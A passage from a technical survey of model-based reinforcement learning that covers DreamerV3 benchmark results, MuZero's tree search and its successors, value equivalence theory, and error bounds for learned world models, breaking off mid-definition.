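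Hafner and colleagues found no settings that worked across all their environments for other common ways of balancing returns against the entropy bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation of the returns amplifies the critic's errors when rewards are rare, because the standard deviation is then almost zero. Adjusting the bonus to hold entropy at a fixed target slows exploration when rewards are rare and leads to worse policies when they are frequent.

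Using percentiles keeps outliers from inflating the range. Suppose 1 rollout in 100 ends in a collision with a return of −363, and the others have returns between 8 and 10. The full range would be 373, and dividing by it would almost erase the difference between a good drive and a mediocre one. The percentile range is at most 2, which preserves that difference. The collision then has a scaled advantage of about −185, so it still strongly affects the actor.

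### Results with one configuration

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, with the same learning rate, loss weights and other algorithm settings throughout. But they varied the *replay ratio*, the number of steps used for training per real step, from 32 to 1,024 to suit the amount of experience each benchmark allows. They mainly compared DreamerV3 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free algorithm that is popular because it works on many problems. They chose one set of PPO settings to do well across all the benchmarks.

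The preprint gives the full scores:

| Benchmark and measure | PPO | DreamerV3 | A strong specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games (median, % of human score) | 180 | 830 | MuZero: 693 |
| ProcGen, 16 games with random levels (normalised mean) | 43 | 66 | PPG: 65 |
| DMLab, 30 tasks in 3D worlds (capped mean, % of human score) | 36 | 71 | IMPALA, with 10 times the data: 66 |
| Atari100k, 26 games with 2 hours of play (mean, % of human score) | 11 | 125 | EfficientZero: 190 |
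| Robot control from images, 20 tasks (mean) | 206 | 786 | DrQ-v2: 705 |
| BSuite, 23 small diagnostic tests (mean, %) | 49 | 66 | Boot DQN: 60 |

(For robot control, the preprint's summary has the labels "mean" and "median" the wrong way round. The individual scores give the means above.)

DreamerV3 beat PPO overall on every benchmark, often by a wide margin, but PPO did better in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and in several ProcGen games. The two algorithms were compared at equal amounts of experience, not equal computing time. PPO runs about ten times faster than DreamerV3 at a replay ratio of 32, unless the environment is the bottleneck. DreamerV3 is therefore most attractive where real experience is hard to collect, as it is for a car.

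Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Crafter and one DMLab task. Each increase in size improved the final score and reduced the experience needed to reach a given score. More training per real environment step also helped. But two tasks are a narrow basis for a general rule, and Hafner and colleagues note in the preprint that the 12-million-parameter model did as well as the default 200-million-parameter model on the robot control tasks.

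### Where specialised methods did better

EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero that searches before each move, scores well above DreamerV3 on Atari100k. Hafner and colleagues point out that it also resets levels early, which changes the test and gives it more varied data. On full Atari, DreamerV3 has the higher median score, but MuZero scored higher in many individual games. MuZero scored 201,154 in Beam Rider against DreamerV3's 37,073, and 604,083 in Road Runner against 150,402.

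DreamerV3's clearest weakness is exploration. In BSuite's exploration category, it scored 0.01, while Boot DQN, a method built to explore, scored 0.68. DreamerV3 scored zero on both versions of the Deep Sea test. The entropy bonus makes the agent vary its actions at random, which rarely produces a long, precise sequence. Training on imagined trajectories doesn't solve this problem, because a reward predictor trained on data without rewards has no examples from which to learn to predict one.

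DreamerV3 also had difficulty controlling complex bodies. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) ran it with its recommended settings on simulated dogs and humanoids, using joint positions and similar measurements as input. The maximum score on these tasks is about 1,000.

| Task | DreamerV3 | SAC (model-free) | TD-MPC2 (plans at each step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, walking | 47 | 42 | 933 |
| Dog, running | 26 | 15 | 358 |
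| Humanoid, walking | 2 | 364 | 899 |
| Humanoid, running | 1 | 83 | 344 |

The dog has 38 action dimensions and the humanoid has 24, compared with 4 for a hopping robot on which DreamerV3 scored 198. These results limit the claim that one configuration works everywhere, but they don't contradict Hafner and colleagues' results, because their control benchmark includes neither the dog nor the humanoid.

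### Diamonds in Minecraft

To collect a diamond in Minecraft, a player must cut wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better pickaxe, smelt iron for a better one still, and then dig deep underground. The world is different in every episode. Earlier researchers relied on recordings of human play or on an adaptive curriculum, which chose practice tasks to suit the agent's progress.

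DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum. It received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items, plus tiny rewards for gaining health and tiny penalties for losing it. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and each run took about nine days on a single GPU. According to the project page by Hafner and colleagues, the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. They also trained three model-free algorithms for comparison, none of which found a diamond.

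By the end of training, DreamerV3 still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of the other algorithms, so it typically obtained about nine of the 12 items in an episode. Expert human players need 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond (Scientific American, 2025), and an episode lasts at most 30 minutes.

Hafner and colleagues also changed the game so that blocks break within a few steps, as earlier researchers had done. Normally, a player breaks a block by holding down a button, which for the agent can mean repeating one action for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy that picks among 25 actions at random would choose that action 400 times in a row with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>560</sup>. The agent could also craft an item with a single command.

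The model-free algorithms also played Minecraft with faster block breaking and simpler crafting, so these changes don't explain why only DreamerV3 succeeded. They do matter for comparisons with VPT, an earlier system that learned from human play and then used 720 GPUs for nine days, because VPT had to break blocks at normal speed and craft with mouse movements.

This result is more surprising because the rollouts were too short to cover the route from wood to diamond, or even the cutting of a tree at normal speed. The critic has to learn about distant rewards over many updates. When a rollout ends in a state that the critic values highly, the critic learns to value the earlier states more too, and later rollouts can end in those. At a discount of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for only 5% of its size, so the rewards for intermediate items were probably essential.

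### Robots and drones

All these tests took place in games or simulations. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues had earlier applied Dreamer to physical robots in *DayDreamer* (2023). Researchers have since applied the Dreamer approach to driving, which a later section covers.

Li and colleagues found that plain DreamerV3 did poorly on drone tasks. In one simulated task, a quadrotor had to fly through a series of moving gates. The table gives the average number of gates passed in 512 steps.

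| Method | Gates moving at up to 1 m/s | Up to 1.5 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| DiffDreamer | 16 | 12 | 8 |

PPO clearly beat DreamerV3 at flying a drone through moving gates, whereas DreamerV3 had beaten PPO on Hafner and colleagues' benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that DreamerV3 had too much to learn at once, because its world model had to predict both the gates' movement and the drone's fast, precise physics, while rewards for passing a gate were rare.

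DiffDreamer models the gates and the drone separately. A learned world model predicts how the gates will move, and known equations of flight determine how the drone will respond. At each imagined step, the same action updates both. Because the equations are differentiable, training can calculate directly how a small change in thrust would affect the rewards for smooth flight towards the gate. Passing a gate is an all-or-nothing event with no useful derivative, so the critic handles that reward. Removing either kind of reward hurt performance. At the lowest gate speed, the drone passed 7 gates without the smooth rewards and 2 without the reward for passing a gate.

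The trained policies also flew a real quadrotor, running on its onboard computer more than 100 times a second. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the drone and the gates, so these flights did not test whether the drone could fly using its own camera. Li and colleagues present the flights as a proof of concept and report no success rate.

### Adding planning at the moment of decision

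An actor trained in imagination selects each action quickly, without planning, even when a little more computation would improve the choice. Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC keeps the trained actor but also plans with the world model before each real action. MPC stands for *model predictive control*, the kind of planning PlaNet uses, which makes a new plan after every action.

The planner starts with five rollouts of the policy. For each one, it adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the final state. The world model is differentiable, so the planner can calculate how to change each action to raise that total, and it adjusts all the actions slightly in that direction. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence. At the next step, it blends 10% of the previous plan into the new one.

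Spieler and Behnke added this planner to the original 2020 Dreamer, not DreamerV3, and used it both during and after training. They tested it on four control tasks with images as input. The average score rose from 751 to 836 for a running cheetah, from 182 to 298 for a hopping robot, and from 575 to 632 for a running walker. On the fourth task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, it rose from 134 to 147, a gain far smaller than the variation between runs. The planner evaluated the model only 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, but it took 45 milliseconds on a powerful desktop GPU while PlaNet took 31. This was partly because calculating gradients through Dreamer's recurrent network is slow. Both are too slow for Li and colleagues' drone, which needed a new command every 10 milliseconds.

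In their main experiments, Spieler and Behnke subtracted a penalty wherever several value networks disagreed, to steer the planner away from actions with overestimated returns. These experiments used BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitating a planner. Dream-MPC raised the score of BMPC's policy from 428 to 874 on a humanoid benchmark, but only from 706 to 725 on standard control tasks, averaged over eight tasks each. On a set of robot-arm tasks, the success rate fell from 83% to 79%. The benefit also depended on a good starting policy. When they replaced the policy's proposals with random ones for a running humanoid, the score fell from 531 to 7, even though they used 512 candidates instead of five and five rounds of adjustment instead of one.

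## How MuZero searches over predicted rewards and values

MuZero depends on planning throughout, unlike Dream-MPC, which adds planning to an actor that can already work without it. MuZero searches a tree of possible futures before every real action, and its policy learns by imitating the results of that search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a successor to AlphaZero, which had reached superhuman strength in board games. AlphaZero used the exact rules of each game to work out what followed from a move, and MuZero replaces those rules with a learned model.

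### Three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks, trained together:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k).$$

The *representation function*, $h$, turns recent observations into a latent state, $s^0$ (Schrittwieser and colleagues call it the hidden state). The *dynamics function*, $g$, takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The *prediction function*, $f$, takes a latent state and estimates a probability for each action, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value, $v$. The superscript counts imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the latent state after three imagined actions.

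In Atari games, $h$ receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions and outputs a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in total. Unlike DreamerV3, MuZero carries no memory from one real step to the next. If a child had walked behind the van before the oldest of the 32 frames, the latent state would contain no information about the child.

### The loss over five steps

Each training example starts at some moment $t$ in a stored game. The representation function computes $s^0$ from the observations up to that moment. The dynamics function then runs five times, using the five actions that the agent really took next, but none of the later observations. Training compares the predictions at every step with what happened:

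$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real one, $u$, and does not apply at $k=0$, before the first imagined action. The second compares the predicted value with a target, $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In Atari, it is the sum of the next ten real rewards and the search's value estimate for the state that follows them, all discounted. The third term compares the predicted action probabilities with $\pi$, the probabilities the search produced at that point in the game. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

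Atari rewards vary widely in size, so MuZero compresses them, much as DreamerV3 later did. It uses a function close to a square root, which turns 1,000 into about 32. The network then predicts a probability distribution over the 601 integers from −300 to 300.

The latent state only has to contain what the model needs to predict rewards, values and the results of searches. No term in the loss compares it with an image or a board position, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the observation, and the latent state doesn't have to match the real state of the environment. In the car example, the latent state can leave out the van's colour without penalty.

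### Value equivalence

A model can predict the wrong next state and still lead to the right decision. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is possible. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, a one-step lookahead. It takes any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and computes a new number for a state $s$ from the expected reward and the expected number one step later:

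$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma v(S')\right].$$

Here, the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, and the environment determines the next state $S'$. Replacing the environment with a learned model gives a second update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

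Suppose slowing down gives a reward of 0.5 and leads with equal probability to a state with value 10 or a state with value 6. A model predicts the same reward but always a third state, with value 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of slowing down is 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7 under both the true dynamics and the model. The model therefore gives the correct value for slowing down even though it predicts the wrong next state.

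A second function gives the values of the same states under a more reckless policy, which are 10, −20 and 2. The real update is now 0.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4, while the model's is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3. Because the updates differ, the model is no longer value equivalent. Each new policy or function can exclude more models, until only a perfect model remains.

Determining the transition probabilities fully usually takes many functions. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, these probabilities can vary in 39,600 independent ways. According to Grimm and colleagues' bound, requiring a model to produce the right updates for 4 policies and 10 functions could still leave up to 36,000 of them undetermined. The number falls to zero only with 100 independent functions.

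This freedom is useful when a network is too small to model everything. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of models for three simple tasks: crossing four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state accurately, especially when capacity was most limited.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) then applied the Bellman update repeatedly instead of once. Repeated updates make any starting function converge to the policy's true value function, $v_\pi$. A model is *properly* value equivalent if each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many different models can satisfy this even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, because they can differ in features that don't affect value. One such model of the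 four rooms included diagonal moves that the environment did not allow, but these errors cancelled out in the values. If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment.

### How this applies to MuZero

The 2021 paper relates this theory to a simplified version of MuZero's loss, which uses squared errors and leaves out the policy term:

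$$\ell(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[(z_{t+k} - v^k)^2 + (u_{t+k} - r^k)^2\right].$$

For the policy $\pi$ that collected the data, and some constant $C$, Grimm and colleagues show that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s_t)\right] \ge \left\lVert v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \right\rVert^2.$$

The right-hand side measures how far $K$ updates in the model move the true value function. This distance is zero if the model is properly value-equivalent.

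The proof has two main steps. First, an average squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error, so a low loss means that the model's expected rewards and values are close to the real ones. Second, the loss limits the errors in the learned value function, the values predicted after $K$ steps, and the predicted rewards, and the distance on the right is at most the sum of these three errors.

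This explains why MuZero's training can produce a useful model, but the guarantee is weak in practice. The proof assumes that the value error in the worst state is not too far above the average. With MuZero's Atari settings ($\gamma = 0.997$, ten real rewards and $K = 5$), $C$ is larger than 4,700 even in the most favourable case, so a small but nonzero loss guarantees little.

A more serious limitation is that the result covers only one policy, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires it to hold for all deterministic policies. Search is useful because it considers actions that the current policy would rarely take. If no recorded driver ever sped up beside a parked van, the bound does not guarantee that the model correctly predicts the value of speeding up there. Grimm and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by storing past policies and training MuZero's model to predict their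 values too. This slightly improved the median Atari score after 500 million frames.

### One simulation

MuZero chooses actions with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible action sequences. Each node is a latent state, with the current one at the root, and each branch is an action. For every branch, MuZero stores a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$, a prior probability $P$ from the prediction function, and the predicted reward and next state. Each *simulation* adds one node to the tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases.

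**Selection.** Starting at the root, MuZero repeatedly follows the action with the highest score, until it reaches a branch that it has not yet explored. The score is

$$Q(a) + B\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(a)}, \qquad B = 1.25 + \ln\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{19{,}652}\right),$$

where $n$ is the total number of visits to all the actions available at that node. The first part favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions with a high prior and few visits. Values can be of any size in Atari, so MuZero first rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree.

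Suppose the car has two options, and the search has visited the root's branches ten times:

| | Prior | Visits | Value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.7 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.7 × 3.162 / 9 × 1.2506 = 0.308 | 0.808 |
| Slow down | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 3.162 / 3 × 1.2506 = 0.395 | 0.945 |

Here 3.162 is the square root of the ten visits, and 1.2506 is the value of $B$. The next simulation explores slowing down, which has only a slightly higher value and is favored mostly because it has had so few visits.

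The logarithm in the formula raises $B$ only slightly, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 visits, and becomes important only after many thousands.

In the expansion step, the dynamics function predicts a reward and a new latent state for the unexplored branch. This state becomes a new node, and the prediction function supplies priors for the actions from that node.

The prediction function also estimates the new node's value, which is the total future reward expected from that point, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game. Each simulation runs the dynamics function and the prediction function at most once each.

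In the backup step, MuZero updates the average value of each action along the path back to the root. Suppose the path consists of slowing down twice, with a predicted reward of 0.5 each time, and the new node has a value of 8. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the second action has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7, and the first has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.7 = 7.43. If the first action averaged 7.0 over two earlier visits, its new average is (2 × 7.0 + 7.43)/3 = 7.14.

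(The formula printed in the MuZero paper leaves out the reward for the action being updated. This appears to be a slip, and makes no difference in board games, where rewards come only at the end. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, give a version that includes it.)

### From visit counts to actions and training targets

MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. After the last simulation, it chooses a real action according to the visit counts at the root:

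$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. In Atari, it was 1 for the first half of training, then 0.5, and finally 0.25.

If the two values in the example stayed at 0.50 and 0.55, the visit counts after 50 visits would be 32 for keeping speed and 18 for slowing down. At a temperature of 1, the car would slow down 36% of the time. The policy is trained to match these visit fractions, so training would raise the prior for slowing down from 0.30 towards 0.36. The next search in a similar situation would start from the higher prior, and training on its visit counts could raise the prior further.

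The example also shows that visit counts are a good guide to the best action only when there are enough of them to overcome a poor prior. Slowing down has the higher value, but keeping speed has more visits because its prior was so high. At a temperature of 0.25, the car would keep its speed 91% of the time. With 800 visits, the counts would be about 345 for keeping speed and 455 for slowing down, so the car would be more likely to slow down.

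### Results in 2019 and 2020

Schrittwieser and colleagues posted their results in 2019 and published them in *Nature* in 2020. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network did less computation per node.

AlphaZero used the rules throughout its search to find the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero searched without the rules, except that it received a list of legal moves for the real position at the root. Deeper in the tree, it could consider illegal moves, but the network soon gave them very low priors because they never occurred in the training games. The search could also continue past the end of a game, where the model was trained to keep predicting the same value.

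In Atari, MuZero's median score over 57 games was 2,041% of a human tester's, after training on 20 billion frames per game. That is more than ten years of continuous play, but training took only 12 hours on 40 of Google's TPU chips. The best previous method, the model-free R2D2, had scored 1,921% with 37.5 billion frames, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the 57 games. Despite the high median, MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are very rare.

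A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used much less data. It returns to old games and repeats the searches with the latest network, which gives better training targets without any new play. These fresh results served as the policy target in 80% of updates. With 200 million frames per game, the median was 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier method at that amount of data. (The 693% for MuZero in the earlier table comes from Hafner and colleagues' comparison.)

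### Large and continuous action spaces

MuZero's original search gives every possible action its own branch. This is practical for Atari's 18 actions or Go's 362 moves, but steering angles are continuous. Dividing each dimension of the action into five steps works for a car with one steering control and one pedal control, because it produces only 25 actions. The simulated dog on which DreamerV3 failed has 38 action dimensions, so the same division would produce about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> actions.

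*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which considers only a small random sample of actions at each node. The sample is biased. If the policy already favours keeping speed, that action will appear more often in the sample and would get a second advantage from its high prior. Sampled MuZero corrects for this by multiplying the prior by $\hat{\beta}/\beta$, where $\hat{\beta}(a)$ is the share of the sample taken up by action $a$ and $\beta(a)$ is the probability of drawing it. When the samples come from the policy itself, $\beta$ equals the prior and cancels it, so every draw has the same weight.

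Hubert and colleagues prove that the result of searching over a sample of actions approaches that of searching over all actions as the sample grows. They applied the method to two sets of continuous control tasks. In Go, the method remained strong even when it considered only a small fraction of possible moves.

### Chance

MuZero's dynamics function always predicts the same next state for a given state and action. This is enough for chess, but not for games with dice or for driving, where a pedestrian may be hidden from view.

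Suppose the car can creep forward for a second to look behind the van. There is a 90% chance that the road is clear and a 10% chance that a child is there. Going is worth 10 if the road is clear and −400 if a child is there, while waiting is worth 8 either way. A driver who looks before deciding can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. A deterministic model has only one state for the moment after creeping forward, so a search using it cannot plan to go if the road is clear and wait if a child is there. If the training data included both choices in both situations, the model's predicted values in that state would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 400 = −31 for going and 8 for waiting. Even with further search, looking first would then be valued at about 8 instead of 9.8.

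The model can also make the opposite error. If the recorded drivers went only when the road was clear, the model could learn that going is always followed by a good result, and would predict a value of 10 for it.

Stochastic MuZero, introduced by Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, adds chance to the search tree by splitting each step in two. An action first leads to an *afterstate*, the situation after the decision but before the chance outcome. The model then assigns probabilities to a set of codes, each of which stands for a possible outcome. When a simulation passes through an afterstate, it draws one of these codes at random (Hecate He, Synced, 2022). The tree can therefore contain different plans depending on whether the road is clear or a child is in it.

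The method matched or beat the best previous results in backgammon and in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. It did so without the perfect simulator that some competing methods used. It also played Go as well as the original MuZero.

### Few simulations

A robot or a car may have time for only a few simulations. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a short search can make a policy worse. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Following the policy gives an average value of 0.2. A search that uses two simulations to try the two most probable actions never finds the good one, so choosing an action from that search gives a value of 0.

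Their system, Gumbel MuZero, samples the actions to try at random, without drawing the same one twice. It adds a random number $g(a)$ from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's probability, and takes the actions with the highest totals. In the example, the good action is among the two sampled about 49% of the time. After evaluating the sampled actions, the search chooses the one with the highest

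$$g(a) + \ln P(a) + \sigma(Q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function that sets how much the values count against the prior. Using the same random numbers in both steps guarantees that the chosen action is, on average, at least as good as one drawn from the policy. This holds only if the values are correct, which a learned model does not guarantee.

With a larger simulation budget, Gumbel MuZero uses Sequential Halving. For example, with 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, it divides 50 simulations among all 16 actions, then 50 among the best eight, 50 among the best four and 50 between the last two.

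It also trains the policy toward a target proportional to $P(a)\,e^{\sigma(Q(a))}$ instead of visit counts. For actions that the search did not try, it replaces $Q(a)$ with an estimate of the state's average value. In the car example, with 25 visits to each action, the target for slowing down would be 95% with the Go settings, compared with 36% from visit counts. The Atari settings give the values less weight, so the target would be 38%.

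The difference was largest for very short searches. In Go on a 9 × 9 board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero needed only two. On the full-sized Go board, with 400 simulations, Danihelka and colleagues found that Gumbel MuZero was at least as strong as MuZero.

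### Little data

Value equivalence allows a model to discard most of the information in its observations, but rewards and values may not be enough to train it. On Atari100k, which allows about two hours of play per game, MuZero's median score was only 23% of the human score. Ye and colleagues identified three causes and addressed each in their system, EfficientZero.

The first cause was a weak training signal, since a reward is a single number, often zero, and value targets are noisy early in training. EfficientZero therefore adds a *consistency loss*. After predicting the next latent state, it encodes the actual next image into a latent state and trains the prediction to match it. This resembles the embedding prediction that later replaced reconstruction in variants of DreamerV3.

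The second cause was that MuZero had to predict exactly when each reward would arrive. In Pong, it may be obvious that a player will miss the ball, but it is hard to predict the frame in which the point will be lost. The search only needs the sum of the rewards along a path, so EfficientZero predicts that sum directly.

The third problem was old data. MuZero's value targets include rewards that the agent earned with an earlier, usually worse policy. EfficientZero uses fewer of these rewards as the data gets older and replaces the rest with a value from a new search.

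Ye and colleagues removed each remedy in turn:

| Version | Mean (% of human score) | Median (% of human score) |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56 | 23 |
| EfficientZero | 194 | 109 |
| Without the consistency loss | 88 | 34 |
| Without predicting summed rewards | 148 | 55 |
| Without the correction for old data | 147 | 84 |

(One passage of the paper gives EfficientZero's scores as 190% and 116%. The first of these is the figure in Hafner and colleagues' comparison.)

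The consistency loss mattered most. To see what it changed, Ye and colleagues froze networks trained with and without it and fitted decoders to their latent states. The decoders could reconstruct the current image from either network's states, but they could reconstruct later images only from the states predicted by the network trained with the loss. In theory, a model can plan well without retaining enough information to reconstruct future images, but with only two hours of data, the model that retained it planned much better. With more data, the other two changes lost most of their benefit, while the consistency loss still made training faster.

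EfficientZero needed a short list of actions, but *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to continuous control by combining Gumbel MuZero's search with sampled actions. Some samples come from the current policy, and others from a flatter distribution that includes actions unlikely under that policy. For old data, the value target is an average over all the simulations in a new search. This average can be badly wrong while the model is still poor, so the system uses real rewards instead early in training and for recent data.

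The tests allowed between 50,000 and 200,000 steps of experience:

| Benchmark | EfficientZero V2 | DreamerV3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari100k, 26 games (mean, % of human score) | 243 | 112 | BBF (model-free): 225 |
| Control from joint positions and similar data, 20 tasks (mean) | 723 | 517 | TD-MPC2: 741 |
| Control from images, 20 tasks (mean) | 726 | 499 | CURL (model-free): 437 |

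EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. It did not beat TD-MPC2 on control from joint positions, but it evaluated only 32 imagined states per decision, compared with TD-MPC2's 9,216. It also did poorly on some tasks, scoring zero in the Atari game Freeway, where the original MuZero scored 22, and 311 to TD-MPC2's 793 on a task of turning an object with a finger. Wang and colleagues report that its lead over other methods shrinks as the amount of data grows, which fits DreamerV3's much higher score of 786 on image-based control in Hafner and colleagues' own tests.

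### New networks for the same search

Recent successors keep MuZero's tree search but change the network it runs on. MuZero's dynamics function must compute the imagined states along a path one after another. *TransZero* (2025) replaces this function with a transformer, which can process a sequence of actions together, and so expands several parts of the tree in parallel.

*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) introduces ScaleZero, which uses one network to learn Atari games, simulated robot control and text adventures, whereas MuZero used a separate network for each game. ScaleZero builds on the earlier UniZero, which also searches in a learned latent space. ScaleZero has a mixture-of-experts design, in which different inputs can use different parts of the network, and it changes its number of parameters during training.

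ObjectZero, from *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), builds on EfficientZero V2 but divides the latent state into separate objects. In driving, such a model could represent the pedestrian separately from the van and the road, and predict how each would move. It would still have to learn from its training signal that the pedestrian matters most to the decision.

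## How accurate the learned models are and how much planning adds

DreamerV3 and MuZero both reach high scores, but their learned models may still be wrong about most of the environment, because an agent can score well with a model that is accurate only in the situations it usually meets.

### Compounding error

In a rollout, each prediction is the input to the next, so a small error can grow. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Suppose a model's prediction of a pedestrian's position is off by at most $\epsilon$ after one step, and each further step multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

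$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1 cm and $L$ is 1.1, the error can reach 32 cm after 15 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. If $L$ is 0.9, it never exceeds 10 cm.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same rate of growth for smooth dynamics, but collisions are not smooth. A one-centimetre error can make the predicted ball miss a paddle that the real ball hits, and the two then move in opposite directions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists such sudden changes, hidden objects and branching futures among the reasons long rollouts are fragile.

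### The simulation lemma

For a decision, these errors matter only if they change the estimated values. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how large that change can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

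Here $V^\pi$ is the value of a policy in the real environment, and $\hat{V}^\pi$ is its value in the model. The largest error in the expected reward is $\epsilon_R$, and the largest error in the next-state probabilities is $\epsilon_T$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the model puts 0.3% of the probability on the wrong next states, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.006.

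DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, as does MuZero in Atari. At that discount, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 333, which is also the highest possible value (a reward of 1 at every step). The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is about 111,000. It is squared because a wrong transition can happen at any step and can change all the rewards after it. With $\epsilon_T = 0.006$, which means the model misplaces 0.3% of the probability per step, the second term is 332. This is nearly the highest possible value, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

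Part of the problem lies in the proof, which assumes that the model can misplace another 0.3% at every step without limit, until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model and reality still share, which is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ after $t$ steps. If $\delta = \epsilon_T/2$ is the share of probability that the model misplaces at each step, the tightest possible bound is

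$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma+\gamma\delta} + \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}.$$

In the example, the limit on the value error falls from 332 to 166. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 every second forever, but the model predicts a 0.3% chance each second that the car will break down for good. The real value is 333 and the model's is 167, so the error reaches the limit. The best policy in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice this limit, so even the tight limit guarantees very little at this discount.

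Typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derived a related bound that separates errors in the dynamics from errors in the reward. The bound held in all 525 simple simulated systems they tested, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual error. In a few systems, the error came within 0.1% of the bound. They also show that random errors in the predicted reward only make training noisier if they average to zero. Using more rollouts reduces this noise but does not remove systematic errors.

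### When the model ranks policies wrongly

Model exploitation needs more than an inaccurate value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by the ranking of policies. A model $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ of the real dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

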